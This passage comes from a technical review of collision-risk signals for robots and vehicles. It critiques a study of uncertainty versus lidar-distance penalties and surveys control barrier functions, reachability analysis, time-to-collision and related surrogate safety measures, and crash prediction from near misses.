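If that description is right, we should expect uncertainty to correlate only weakly with nearness to obstacles, however useful it is in general. The lidar terms included the obstacles' positions and the uncertainty term did not, so the experiment varied both the source of the signal and the information it contained. A fairer comparison would use an ensemble that predicts lidar readings or the chance of contact.

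The classifier reaches an AUC of 0.97, which is surprisingly high given that its listed inputs are the same nine numbers. From the robot's position and speed, it could learn that some parts of the room are riskier on average, or that fast driving is, but not whether an obstacle is in the way in a particular case. Either the network received more inputs than the paper lists, or the labels leaked into the inputs, or the test cases were unusually easy. Without knowing which, it is hard to say how much of the drop from 26% to 14% is due to the outcome labels.

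The AUC of 1.00 for minimum lidar distance is easier to explain. The simulator defines a collision by the distance to an obstacle's edge, which lidar also measures, so a perfect score is nearly guaranteed. The score confirms that the sensor works, but it doesn't show how early the signal would warn of a collision, or how well it would predict a harm that isn't defined by distance.

### The missing numbers

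Wang reports no significance test for the headline result, the rise in collisions from 26% to 34%. With 200 episodes per condition, the counts are 52 and 68, which give a p-value of about 0.08 if treated as independent samples. The published p-value below 0.0001 is for a different comparison, between the uncertainty penalty and the classifier at λ = 5. Every episode ran under both conditions, so the existing data would allow a better, paired test. In that test, the rise would be significant at the 5% level if the penalty changed the outcome of no more than about 66 of the 200 episodes. The steady climb from 26% to 30% to 34% is some further evidence that the effect is real.

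The evidence for the reductions is stronger. By the same rough calculation, even the smallest, from 26% to 14%, has a p-value of about 0.003. That is a reduction of a little under half, not "an order of magnitude" as the paper states. The difference between the classifier's 14% and time-to-collision's 11% could easily be chance.

The paper also doesn't explain why the starting collision rate, 26% at λ = 0, matches none of the four models' rates in the earlier comparison (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%). It doesn't identify which of the models produced the 26%.

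What I would most like to see is how often the robot reached the goal at each λ, because a robot can avoid collisions by hardly going anywhere. At λ = 5, the lidar term makes one metre of clearance worth five metres of progress. Suppose the robot stands 7 m from the goal with 1.6 m of space around it, and the way forward leads through a gap with 0.5 m of clearance to a point 2 m from the goal. Ignoring the small action term, the costs are:

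- stay: 7 − 5 × 1.6 = −1.0
- go: 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5

The planner picks the option with the lower cost, so the robot stays where it is. Wang warns that too large a weight suppresses goal-reaching and recommends the smallest λ that meets the safety target. At λ = 1, staying costs 5.4 and going costs 1.5 in this example, so the robot goes. The 4% collision rate at that weight may therefore be the more useful result, though only a table of goal rates could confirm this.

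The same gap affects the uncertainty penalty. If it slowed the robot down, the moving obstacles had more time to run into it, and collisions could rise even if the robot never preferred a dangerous route. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) shows how to separate such effects. It trained a small drone to avoid obstacles, using a penalty on the uncertainty of the drone's *collision predictor*. It also tested a constant penalty, to check whether the uncertainty estimates helped or the penalty merely slowed the drone down. The constant penalty made the drone safer but much worse at its task. The uncertainty penalty gave a better balance between safety and task performance, which suggests that penalizing uncertainty can help when the uncertainty is about the harm itself.

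Two smaller discrepancies would matter less on their own. The training set supposedly holds about 57,000 steps from 200 episodes, but 200 episodes of 200 steps each would give at most 40,000. According to the appendix, all three equivalence tests would survive a multiple-testing correction that requires p below 0.017, but the p-values listed there include 0.018 and 0.042.

Wang, the sole author, clearly demonstrates in one simulated room that a planner hits far fewer obstacles when its cost function includes the measured distance to them. This result is useful but not surprising, and Wang acknowledges that robots have long used such margins. It is plausible but not proven that the uncertainty penalty did harm, and the reason it would is unknown.

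The paper also presents its approach as a fifth answer to objective mismatch, next to the four families that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified in 46 papers. Those families change how the model or the policy learns:

- correcting for training data that don't match what the policy will meet
- treating model learning and control as a single problem of inference
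- asking the model only to get the value of situations right
- training the model through the planner, so that both serve the same objective

Adding a distance term to the cost function does not change the model's training. It fixes a cost function that left out the harm, which seems to me a different problem.

### Has anyone else found the same?

There appears to be no replication or published reply so far, and the longer companion paper that Wang announced doesn't seem to have come out. The workshop's organizers promised double-blind review in the call for papers, though a workshop devoted to world feedback is a favorable venue for this thesis. The result would be easy to check, since Wang writes that the code accompanies the paper and that all the experiments take about four days on one workstation.

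The closest independent evidence comes from simulated homes. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied programs that follow spoken-style directions such as "go downstairs and turn left", and tested which signals predict a collision within the next three actions. Distances from a depth camera and a memory of where the robot had got stuck predicted collisions better than the program's own action scores, including how evenly those scores were spread. The scores reflect uncertainty about which action to take, so the study doesn't test uncertainty about what will happen next.

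The study by Pham and colleagues supplies the figure that the navigation paper lacks. They built a guard that blocks forward steps when the depth camera or the memory indicates a collision. In a simulator where obstacles stop the robot completely, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the collision steps across five programs. Success rates rose by 7 to 29 percentage points, so the robot was not avoiding collisions by standing still.

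*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares an ensemble with a monitor trained on collision labels. On recorded city drives, the monitor was significantly better than the ensemble at ranking dangerous plans as riskier than safe ones, for all four driving programs tested. In a simulator of dangerous situations, braking whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut one program's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. That monitor used the program's internal features and the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. A version that used only the internal features still cut the rate to 26.5%.

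## How does a measured distance become a safety objective?

Wang's most successful risk term was a plain distance, which leaves out speed. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so a car that can brake at most at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s and 21.3 m to stop from 16 m/s. If the car is 20 m from a wall, its range sensor reads 20 m at either speed, but at 16 m/s it will hit the wall at 4 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

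Distance to the wall is a margin function, which means a function of the state that is positive when no failure is present and negative when one is. It marks the edge of what Hsu and colleagues call the constraint set. A controller needs the edge of the safe set, where failure is still avoidable. For the car, a simple formula gives it:

stopping margin = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The stopping margin is +1.25 m at 15 m/s and −1.3 m at 16 m/s, so it is negative well before the crash. Time-to-collision accounts for speed but not for the brakes. Few machines have such a convenient formula, and control engineers have two general methods for the others.

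### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function is a margin h for which the machine always has at least one action that keeps h from falling too fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition as

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. Far from the boundary the margin may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. A machine that starts with a positive margin and obeys the rule therefore never crosses zero.

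Digital controllers act in steps, and Liang, Yang and Dai (2025), in *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation*, use a version for that case:

h after the step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s with a stopping margin h of 1.25 m, and each time step lasts 0.1 s. If it keeps its speed for one step, it moves 1.5 m closer and still needs 18.75 m to stop, so h drops to −0.25 m. If it brakes fully, h stays at 1.25 m because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap. The constant γ sets the minimum braking required between these two cases.

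| γ | Lowest h allowed after the step | Gentlest braking that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.625 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 1.125 m | 5.5 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter acts only at the last moment. Lower values make it intervene earlier and more smoothly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this range of behavior as a setting for the engineer to choose. At γ = 0.5, the filter passes a request to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged but replaces a request to coast with braking at 3.5 m/s², the smallest change that meets the rule.

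How well the rule works depends on how the margin h is defined. Suppose an engineer uses only the distance to the wall as h, with γ = 0.1. At 15 m/s the car covers 1.5 m per step, a tenth of 15 m, so the filter lets it continue at full speed until the wall is 15 m away. The car needs nearly 4 m more than that to stop.

The trouble is that braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) handles this for a drone by adding a second condition, which limits how fast the drone may approach an obstacle based on the remaining margin. The filter then applies the barrier rule to that condition. For the car, the simplest such condition would be a speed limit proportional to its distance from the wall. With brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s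 could obey this limit only if it began slowing 37.5 m from the wall, which is twice its stopping distance. The general method needs no formula for stopping distance, but it needs more space to stop the car.

In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the unfiltered drone cut 1.4 to 1.6 m into the padded zones around obstacles. The filtered drone followed the edges of those zones to within a millimetre, but the model was idealised, with known, stationary obstacles.

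The proof of this result assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable action, but limited acceleration may leave none. For example, the car at 16 m/s already has a negative stopping margin, so the rule requires the margin to rise, but full braking only keeps it constant. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out in advance where such conflicts arise, though only for machines with linear dynamics.

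### The worst margin still to come

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set from the failure set, so the designer doesn't have to guess a suitable h. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, write it for a machine that acts in steps. With l for the margin function, the equation is

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

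- l(s) is the margin in the present state s.
- s′ is the state that follows after an action, and V(s′) is its value.
- The maximum picks the best action available.
- The minimum keeps the smaller of the two numbers, so a comfortable margin now can't make up for a crash later.

V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

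In an example small enough to work by hand, a toy car drives along a row of cells towards a wall in cell 0. At each step it either keeps its speed or lowers it by one, then moves that many cells. The margin l is the car's cell number, or −1 once it has reached the wall.

If the car starts in cell 3 at speed 3 and keeps that speed, it hits the wall. If it brakes, it reaches cell 1 at speed 2, and braking again still moves it one more cell, into the wall. Cell 1 at speed 2 therefore has the value min{1, −1} = −1, and the starting state has the value min{3, −1} = −1. If the car instead starts in cell 3 at speed 2, it can brake to speed 1, move to cell 2 and stop there, so the value is min{3, 2} = 2.

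| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The margin l is positive in all twelve states, but V is negative in four of them.

A parked car exposes a weakness of the equation. In cell 1 at speed 0 the next state is the same as the present one, so V = min{1, V}. The right answer, 1, solves this, but so does −5. A program that starts with V = l and updates the whole table until nothing changes gets the right answer. A network that learns from samples and starts with arbitrary values may not. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which mixes in some of the present margin:

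V(s) = (1 − p) × l(s) + p × min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

The constant p can be read as the chance that the run continues. For the parked car, 1 is now the only solution. However, a low p can make an unsafe state count as safe. The doomed car in cell 3 at speed 3 has a value of −0.42 at p = 0.9 but +0.62 at p = 0.7. The values approach the original ones only as p approaches 1.

The other limit is the size of the table. With 100 steps for each quantity, a table of distances and speeds has 10,000 entries, and a table of six quantities has a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore replaces the table with a learned approximation, as Tabbara and colleagues do. But according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning the values takes many samples, and it is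 hard to guarantee safety while the machine is still collecting them.

### Where the model comes back in

Both methods need a model of the machine's dynamics, because the barrier rule compares h now with h after each possible action, and the reachability equation contains the next state, s′. Measuring the margin in the world therefore grounds the definition of failure, but the forecast remains as uncertain as the dynamics model.

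In the braking example, the model is a single number, a deceleration of 6 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s. Its stopping margin is then −8.1 m instead of +1.25 m, even with a perfect distance reading.

If the model is simple and well established, the method can work very well. Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, simulated a satellite that photographs an object of 50 m radius in orbit and must stay at least 10 m from its surface. They placed a barrier filter under the controller, with the margin

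h = √(2 × greatest acceleration × distance to the keep-out zone) − closing speed

The square root is the highest speed from which the satellite can still stop in time. For the car at 20 m, it would be 15.5 m/s, between the safe and unsafe speeds. The satellite entered the zone in 33% of episodes without the filter and in none of 2,000 episodes with it, which puts the true rate with the filter below 0.15% with 95% confidence, at least in this simulator. With the filter, the satellite still photographed 99.2% of the surface on average.

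The 33% figure may overstate the filter's benefit. Pilone and Bucchioni don't identify the controller it protected, and the figure is close to the 32.5% for a planner that they deliberately gave a wrong estimate of its own position. One of their trained policies failed in only about 7% of episodes, so a filter would have had fewer failures to prevent with that policy.

They also trained a controller inside a learned world model, DreamerV3, and it used far too much fuel. Measured as total change in speed, its fuel use was 22 to 33 m/s per episode, while another learning method brought this below 6 m/s. When they cut the thrust by 72% inside the world model, the predicted return hardly changed. The model had left fuel out of its representation, although fuel was part of the reward. A collision filter that took its distances from a model like this could lose them in the same way. The barrier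 filter instead works from position, speed and a known thrust limit.

### Reading the sensor now, or looking ahead

A controller needs to check only one step ahead if its margin already accounts for the future, as the stopping margin and V do. A measured distance alone does not, so the controller has to check it over a longer forecast. For Wang's lidar term, the planner evaluated distances along ten predicted steps.

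Liang and colleagues combined the two ideas on a wheeled robot with a depth camera. Their planner predicts 30 steps ahead, assumes that moving obstacles keep their velocity, and applies the barrier rule at every step. On a simulated 15 m course with tables and pedestrians, it reached the goal in 100% of runs. A planner that also looked ahead but represented obstacles as ellipses reached it in 70%, and a filter that used only the current depth reading reached it in 0%. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, and prediction isn't the only difference between the three programs, because the best one also stores obstacles that it has passed. Even so, a filter that uses only the current reading seems badly suited to a crowded room.

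A forecast can also make a filter worse. Tabbara and colleagues trained reachability filters on camera images and ran them in two ways. In one, a network estimates the value of the proposed action directly. In the other, a world model first predicts the next state, and the network evaluates that prediction. They tested both on a simulated humanoid that has to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. For this task, the simulator reported only whether there was contact, so they first had to learn the margin from those labels. R3M and DINO are ready-made networks that turn images into numbers for the filter. The table gives the average number of time steps per episode that the hand spent in contact with the bowl.

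| Image network | Direct estimate | One step ahead in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |
| DINO | 3.52 | 1.86 |

The figure was 4.98 without any filter. The world model built on DINO predicted the next image well, and looking ahead helped. The one built on R3M predicted it poorly, and the filter caused more contact than it prevented.

One response is to require more clearance when the forecast is less certain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a filter that allows an action only if a simple backup controller could afterwards return the machine to a region known to be safe. A learned model forecasts that return, with a spread for each predicted position, and the filter subtracts a multiple of that spread from the distance to each limit. For an accepted risk of 1 in 100,000 per step,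 the multiple is about 4.3, so a spread of 0.1 m reduces the margin by 0.43 m. The filter therefore weighs uncertainty against clearance, whereas a plain uncertainty penalty ignores clearance.

By the end of training, the filter was preventing every violation in ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred earlier, while the model's spreads were still wrong. On a one-legged hopper, the filter overrode the learned policy at every step, which was safe but meant the policy never controlled the hopper.

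### Barriers on real machines

In *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025) computed barriers directly from a small drone's depth sensor, without a map. The sensor supplies up to 100 points on nearby surfaces 15 times a second. The program treats each point as an obstacle to keep 0.7 m away from and gives it a margin that includes the speed of approach. It then combines the margins into one using a smooth version of the minimum, so the most dangerous points have the most influence. The basic version of this calculation takes 0.4 milliseconds for 200 points on the drone's onboard computer.

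In the first flight, a person with a joystick tried to crash the drone in a university hallway. The filter steered it over and around obstacles and stopped it in front of a wall. In the second, the drone flew ellipses at up to 2.75 m/s, and someone put a panel in its way during one lap. It hit nothing in either flight. In the hallway, the merged margin fell below zero a few times. Misyats and colleagues attribute this to obstacles coming into view suddenly, noise, and the drone not following commands exactly. The margin reaches zero while there is still some space left, so the drone can dip below zero without colliding. Ames and colleagues also show that the barrier rule drives a machine back towards the safe set if something pushes it out.

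Other hardware tests are just as small. In *VertexCBF* (2026), a delivery robot with lidar and cameras avoided pedestrians in all ten of its trials. Its true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard that gave 0.15% for the satellite. Larger tests are run in simulation. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports 300 random obstacle courses without a collision. Every failed run ended with the drone stuck at the edge of an obstacle.

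### Subtracting for noise, delay and blind spots

Engineers can convert most sensor problems into distances and subtract them from the margin. Suppose the car's range sensor has a typical error of 0.1 m, and the brakes act on each reading 0.1 s after the sensor takes it.

| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 20.00 m |
| Noise, three times the typical error | −0.30 m |
| Delay, 0.1 s at 15 m/s | −1.50 m |
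| Stopping distance from 15 m/s | −18.75 m |
| Stopping margin | −0.55 m |

The car that seemed to have 1.25 m to spare may not stop in time. To be safe at 20 m, it would have to travel at no more than 14.8 m/s, which is a small reduction. Errors in speed matter more than one might expect. If the car is actually travelling at 15.5 m/s, its stopping distance grows by another 1.3 m.

The same calculation applies to smaller machines. At 2.75 m/s and 15 readings a second, Misyats and colleagues' drone can travel 0.18 m before its next reading, about a quarter of its 0.7 m radius. A map adds another error. The lidar drone in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) stores its surroundings as 20 cm cubes, so a surface can be up to 10 cm from the centre of its cube along each axis. Liang and colleagues use a single buffer of 0.271 m, which they chose based on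 the size of their robot and the accuracy of its camera.

The padding around an obstacle must also allow for disturbances such as wind. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) guarantees only that a disturbed machine stays within a somewhat larger version of the safe set, so the padding must be at least as wide as the extra strip.

In a blind spot there is no reading to subtract from, so the cautious rule is to assume that an obstacle stands just beyond the last visible point. If a parked van hides the road from 12 m onwards, the car has to use 12 m as its distance, and with the same allowances its safe speed falls to 11.3 m/s. This calculation still assumes that whatever is behind the van stays there.

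Misyats and colleagues point out that a drone without a map can't be completely safe if it sees less than half of its surroundings, because it may fly sideways into something it has never seen. Their filter also tries to keep the direction of flight within the sensor's view. The filter can break this constraint, because a strict rule could leave the drone with no permitted action. At the tight ends of the ellipse, the drone did skid slightly out of its field of view.

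## How well does time-to-collision measure danger?

Stopping distance is a good guide to danger when the obstacle is a wall. On a road most obstacles are moving too, so the danger also depends on how fast the gap to them is closing. Time-to-collision divides one by the other:

time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

A car that is 20 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time-to-collision of 4 s. If the gap isn't closing, the value is infinite.

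Time-to-collision comes from research on traffic conflicts, which are encounters that would end in a collision if nobody changed speed or direction. Engineers may wait years for enough crashes at a single junction to show a pattern, while conflicts happen every day. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of 56 sources, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) trace the idea to Hayward, who in 1972 proposed a "scale of danger" for separating routine encounters from those that deserve attention. Many studies now count a conflict as serious if its time-to-collision falls below 1.5 s.

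The time-to-collision formula contains measurements of motion but no data on harm. It can give 1.5 s both at a closing speed of 2 m/s in a car park and at 30 m/s on a motorway, where the crash would have 225 times the energy.

### How driving programs use it

The simplest use of time-to-collision is to trigger emergency braking. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² when its time-to-collision with a wall drops to 1.5 s. At 15 m/s, it is then 22.5 m from the wall and needs 18.75 m to stop, so it stops in time. At 30 m/s, it is 45 m away but needs 75 m, and it hits the wall at 19 m/s. A threshold of 2.5 s would be enough at that speed, but in town it would trigger braking in many encounters that drivers resolve easily.

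A planner can also use the measure to choose between paths. *NAVSIM* is a widely used benchmark for driving programs, built on recorded traffic, and its score comes from a rule-based planner that, as *MomADv2* (2026) describes, picks whichever candidate path scores highest. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the formula:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

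The program under test receives one moment of a recorded drive and outputs a fixed path for the next four seconds, while other road users move as they did in the recording. The time-to-collision score is 1 unless, at some point on the path, the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its speed and direction. *Centaur* (2025) gives that time as one second. A path that fails only this check scores 0.58 overall instead of 1. The measure makes up 5/16 of the weighted average in the benchmark's second version, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes. It makes up 5/7 in another benchmark, HUGSIM, which also counts buildings and fences as obstacles, according to *Latent-WAM* (2026).

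Time-to-collision is now also used in training. The program that won the 2024 NAVSIM competition learned to predict the parts of the score, including time-to-collision, for many candidate paths and used those predictions to choose among them. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists many other programs whose training or data selection depends on time-to-collision, as well as technical standards in several countries that use it.

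The time-to-collision check is easy to pass. A network given only its own car's motion and navigation goal, with no information about traffic, passed it in 83.6% of scenes, while programs with cameras passed in about 93%. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight programs' NAVSIM results with their results on longer drives in a simulator where other road users react. The time-to-collision part of NAVSIM had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the simulator's driving score, compared with 0.83 for the progress part.

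With eight programs, a correlation of 0.59 could well be chance (p is about 0.12). It also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which had the best time-to-collision result but came fifth in the simulator. Without it, the correlation is about 0.79. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low simulator rank to penalties for driving too slowly, although they say the version of the test they used leaves slow driving out of the driving score. That score also combines collisions with route completion, so the comparison is weak evidence about crashes alone.

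### Two cars, five metres apart

Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 5 m, both travelling at 30 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so time-to-collision is infinite. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to react. In that second the leader covers 26 m and the follower 30 m, which leaves a gap of 1 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The follower then brakes just as hard, so the closing speed stays at 8 m/s, and the cars collide about 0.13 s later.

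The table compares three measures during that second. Required deceleration is the minimum braking needed to slow the follower to the leader's current speed before contact. It equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. Modified time-to-collision, which Salah and colleagues recommend for stop-and-go traffic, also accounts for the cars' current accelerations.

| Time since the leader braked | Gap | Closing speed | Time-to-collision | Modified time-to-collision | Required deceleration |
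|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before | 5.0 m | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| 0.17 s | 4.9 m | 1.3 m/s | 3.7 s | 0.95 s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 0.37 s | 4.5 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.75 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 8.0 m/s | 0.13 s | 0.12 s | 32 m/s² |

If both cars brake equally hard, the follower needs an extra 30 m of road for every second of delay. With a gap of 5 m, a delay of more than 0.17 s causes a collision. An alarm set to a time-to-collision of 1.5 s goes off 0.37 s after the leader starts braking, when even instant braking would be too late. Required deceleration is no better here, because at that moment it is only 1 m/s². Modified time-to-collision becomes finite as soon as the leader brakes, but until then it is infinite, like the ordinary version.

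Time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's own speed, is 0.17 s from the start. That is exactly the longest the follower can delay braking and still avoid a collision, so time headway shows that the cars are too close before either one brakes. But it ignores whether the car in front is pulling away, so it can be short even when the gap is growing.

### Paths that cross

Suppose a pedestrian leaves a car's path when the car is 15 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. If both keep the same speed, they never meet, so time-to-collision is infinite throughout. But if the pedestrian had stumbled in the car's path, the car would have hit them, because it needs 18.75 m to stop.

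Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next one entering it, does register this encounter. Here it is one second. But as Salah and colleagues point out, it can't be measured until the second road user has arrived, so it can help a city choose which crossing to rebuild but can't warn the driver. To predict it, a program has to assume how both road users will move.

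Two-dimensional time-to-collision is the time until the predicted outlines of two road users first overlap. It can be used for turning and merging, where a single gap along the lane means little. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that one-dimensional time-to-collision can be off by about 20% even at values below 1.5 s.

### Three newer measures

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, start from what is normal. A network learns how much space road users usually keep from each other in a given context, such as their speeds and directions, and optionally the weather and the road surface. The risk score depends on P, the share of comparable encounters with more space than this one:

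risk = log₁₀( ln 0.5 / ln P )

If half of comparable encounters have more space, the risk score is 0. If 99% do, the score is 1.84, meaning this spacing has an even chance of being the tightest among 69 such encounters. For the two cars above, the score should be high before the leader brakes if most drivers at 30 m/s leave more than 5 m. But tailgating would count as normal in traffic where everyone does it.

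The new measure can be trained without crash records, but its test used 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the driving of more than 3,300 people. On a summary of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of dangerous events that set off an alarm), the new measure scored 0.90, the best of the four older measures scored 0.84, and two-dimensional time-to-collision scored 0.82. At each measure's most accurate setting, the new measure's median warning came 2.6 s before impact, slightly later than the 2.8 s for two-dimensional time-to-collision.

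Jiao and colleagues write that their measure consistently outperforms the others across types of encounter, but their results for rear-end events, which make up over two-thirds of the test, don't fully support this. On those events, a later version of the measure scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for two-dimensional time-to-collision and 0.91 for the best of the other measures. It did perform best when the alarm had to catch at least 80% of dangerous events.

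The test set's records don't identify which road user the car nearly hit, so the study chose one by a vote among the measures under test, including several versions of the new one. It excluded events where the vote was unclear, which removed nearly half of the 4,875 candidates and probably the hardest ones. Of the remaining events, 96% are near-crashes, which the study defined by a sudden evasive manoeuvre, so the results mostly show how well the new measure predicts swerving and hard braking.

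Cheng and colleagues measure how hard a collision would be to avoid. Their evasive acceleration is the smallest constant relative acceleration between two road users, in any direction, that prevents contact. If a car is closing at 10 m/s on a cyclist 20 m ahead, time-to-collision is 2 s whether the car would clip the cyclist's elbow or hit the bicycle squarely. Braking alone would take 2.5 m/s² in both cases. A sideways acceleration of about 0.25 m/s² is enough if their paths overlap by half a metre, and about 1 m/s² if they overlap by two metres.

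The measure also falls once an evasive manoeuvre starts to work. In one recorded merge, two-dimensional time-to-collision reached its lowest value, 1.64 s, when the conflict was almost over, and then jumped to infinity. Evasive acceleration had peaked earlier at 1.21 m/s² and had dropped to 0.07 m/s² by then.

Cheng and colleagues compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 44,180 encounters that ended without a crash. They set each measure's alarm to go off in a fixed share of the harmless encounters, then recorded how long before impact the alarm came on and stayed on.

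| Median warning before impact | Alarm in 10% of harmless encounters | Alarm in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Time-to-collision | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

Jiao and colleagues estimate that drivers need 1 to 1.3 s to react, and they ask for at least 1.5 s of warning. Evasive acceleration gives that much warning only at its looser setting, which triggers an alarm about every four minutes in city traffic. A machine that brakes within a tenth of a second could use the stricter setting, which gives less warning.

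The crashes and the harmless encounters came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect differences in roads, speeds or reconstruction methods. All the measures were tested on the same data, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute figures. Evasive acceleration doesn't solve the two-car problem, because the cars never touch if both keep their present motion, and the measure therefore stays at zero until the leader brakes. Cheng and colleagues also didn't compare evasive acceleration with the learned measure of Jiao and colleagues.

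*DaVoS*, by He, Wang and colleagues, proposes a score that accounts for delay. It subtracts the distance the car will travel before a new decision can take effect from the distance to the first conflict on the car's planned path. An S-shaped curve converts the difference to a score from 0 to 100, where a difference of zero gives 50.

The score for the two cars depends on what counts as a conflict. With a one-second delay and the settings from the paper's examples, the score is 89 if only contact counts, because no contact is predicted within the eight-second horizon. It is 43 if any gap under 50 m counts, as in those examples. The score also leaves out braking distance. A car travelling at 15 m/s can't stop in time if it is 15 m from a wall, but by this calculation it still has 13.5 m to spare with a 0.1 s delay.

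He and colleagues present the score as a way to compare systems under identical settings, not as a safety certificate, and acknowledge that it depends on the planner's predictions. They illustrate it on two synthetic highway scenes and use no crash data. In one scene, the score drops before another car cuts in, while time-to-collision doesn't, but they gave only their score a prediction of the lane change.

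### Do near misses predict crashes?

Researchers usually validate a conflict measure by correlating it with accident counts, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains. A good correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because busy junctions have more conflicts and more accidents. The number of accidents per conflict also tends to vary, so a ratio from one junction may be wrong for another.

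Extreme-value methods, which Songchitruksa and Tarko introduced to this field in 2006, try to do without accident records. They fit a curve to the most serious conflicts and extend it to a time-to-collision of zero, where a crash occurs. In the version that Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use, the chance that a serious conflict becomes a crash is

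(1 + ξ × u / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the time-to-collision below which a conflict counts as serious, σ describes the spread of values below u, and ξ describes how the curve ends. At one junction the fit gave u = 1.4 s, σ = 0.41 and ξ = −0.28, which makes the chance of a crash about 1 in 70,000. Raising σ by about 2%, to 0.42, would make the chance 1 in 16,000 and more than quadruple the number of predicted crashes.

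A negative ξ also means that the curve stops at some value. At another junction it stopped at about 0.23 s, so the estimated chance of a crash was zero, although police had recorded two crashes there in three years.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five junctions in Leeds. They ran five one-hour simulations of each junction, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the predictions, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded crash rates. Only three junctions did so when they pooled the five hours, although pooling should have made the fit more reliable.

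The intervals are very wide because the five junctions had 17 recorded crashes in total over three years. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 crashes a year against the method's 0.61, though picking that number would have required the crash records. The formula for the yearly total is also puzzling because, as printed, it multiplies the chance of a crash from a single serious conflict by the number of observation periods in a year and leaves out how many such conflicts each period contained. A junction with twice as many conflicts of the same kind would therefore get the same prediction.

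Counting the simulated crashes directly gave far worse predictions. It predicted no crashes at three of the junctions, and 1,752 and 47,304 a year at the other two. Liu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few crashes for the model to imitate how people cause them. A standard rule-based simulator with its default settings produced no crashes, and the predictions based on its conflicts were all either zero or invalid.

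Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is plausible for drivers who misjudge gaps, since they misjudge many by a little and a few by a lot. It is less plausible for a driver who never looks up, or for a driverless car whose software fails to recognise a particular kind of trailer. Such a car may have very few near misses before it encounters that kind of trailer.

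### What the measure needs from perception

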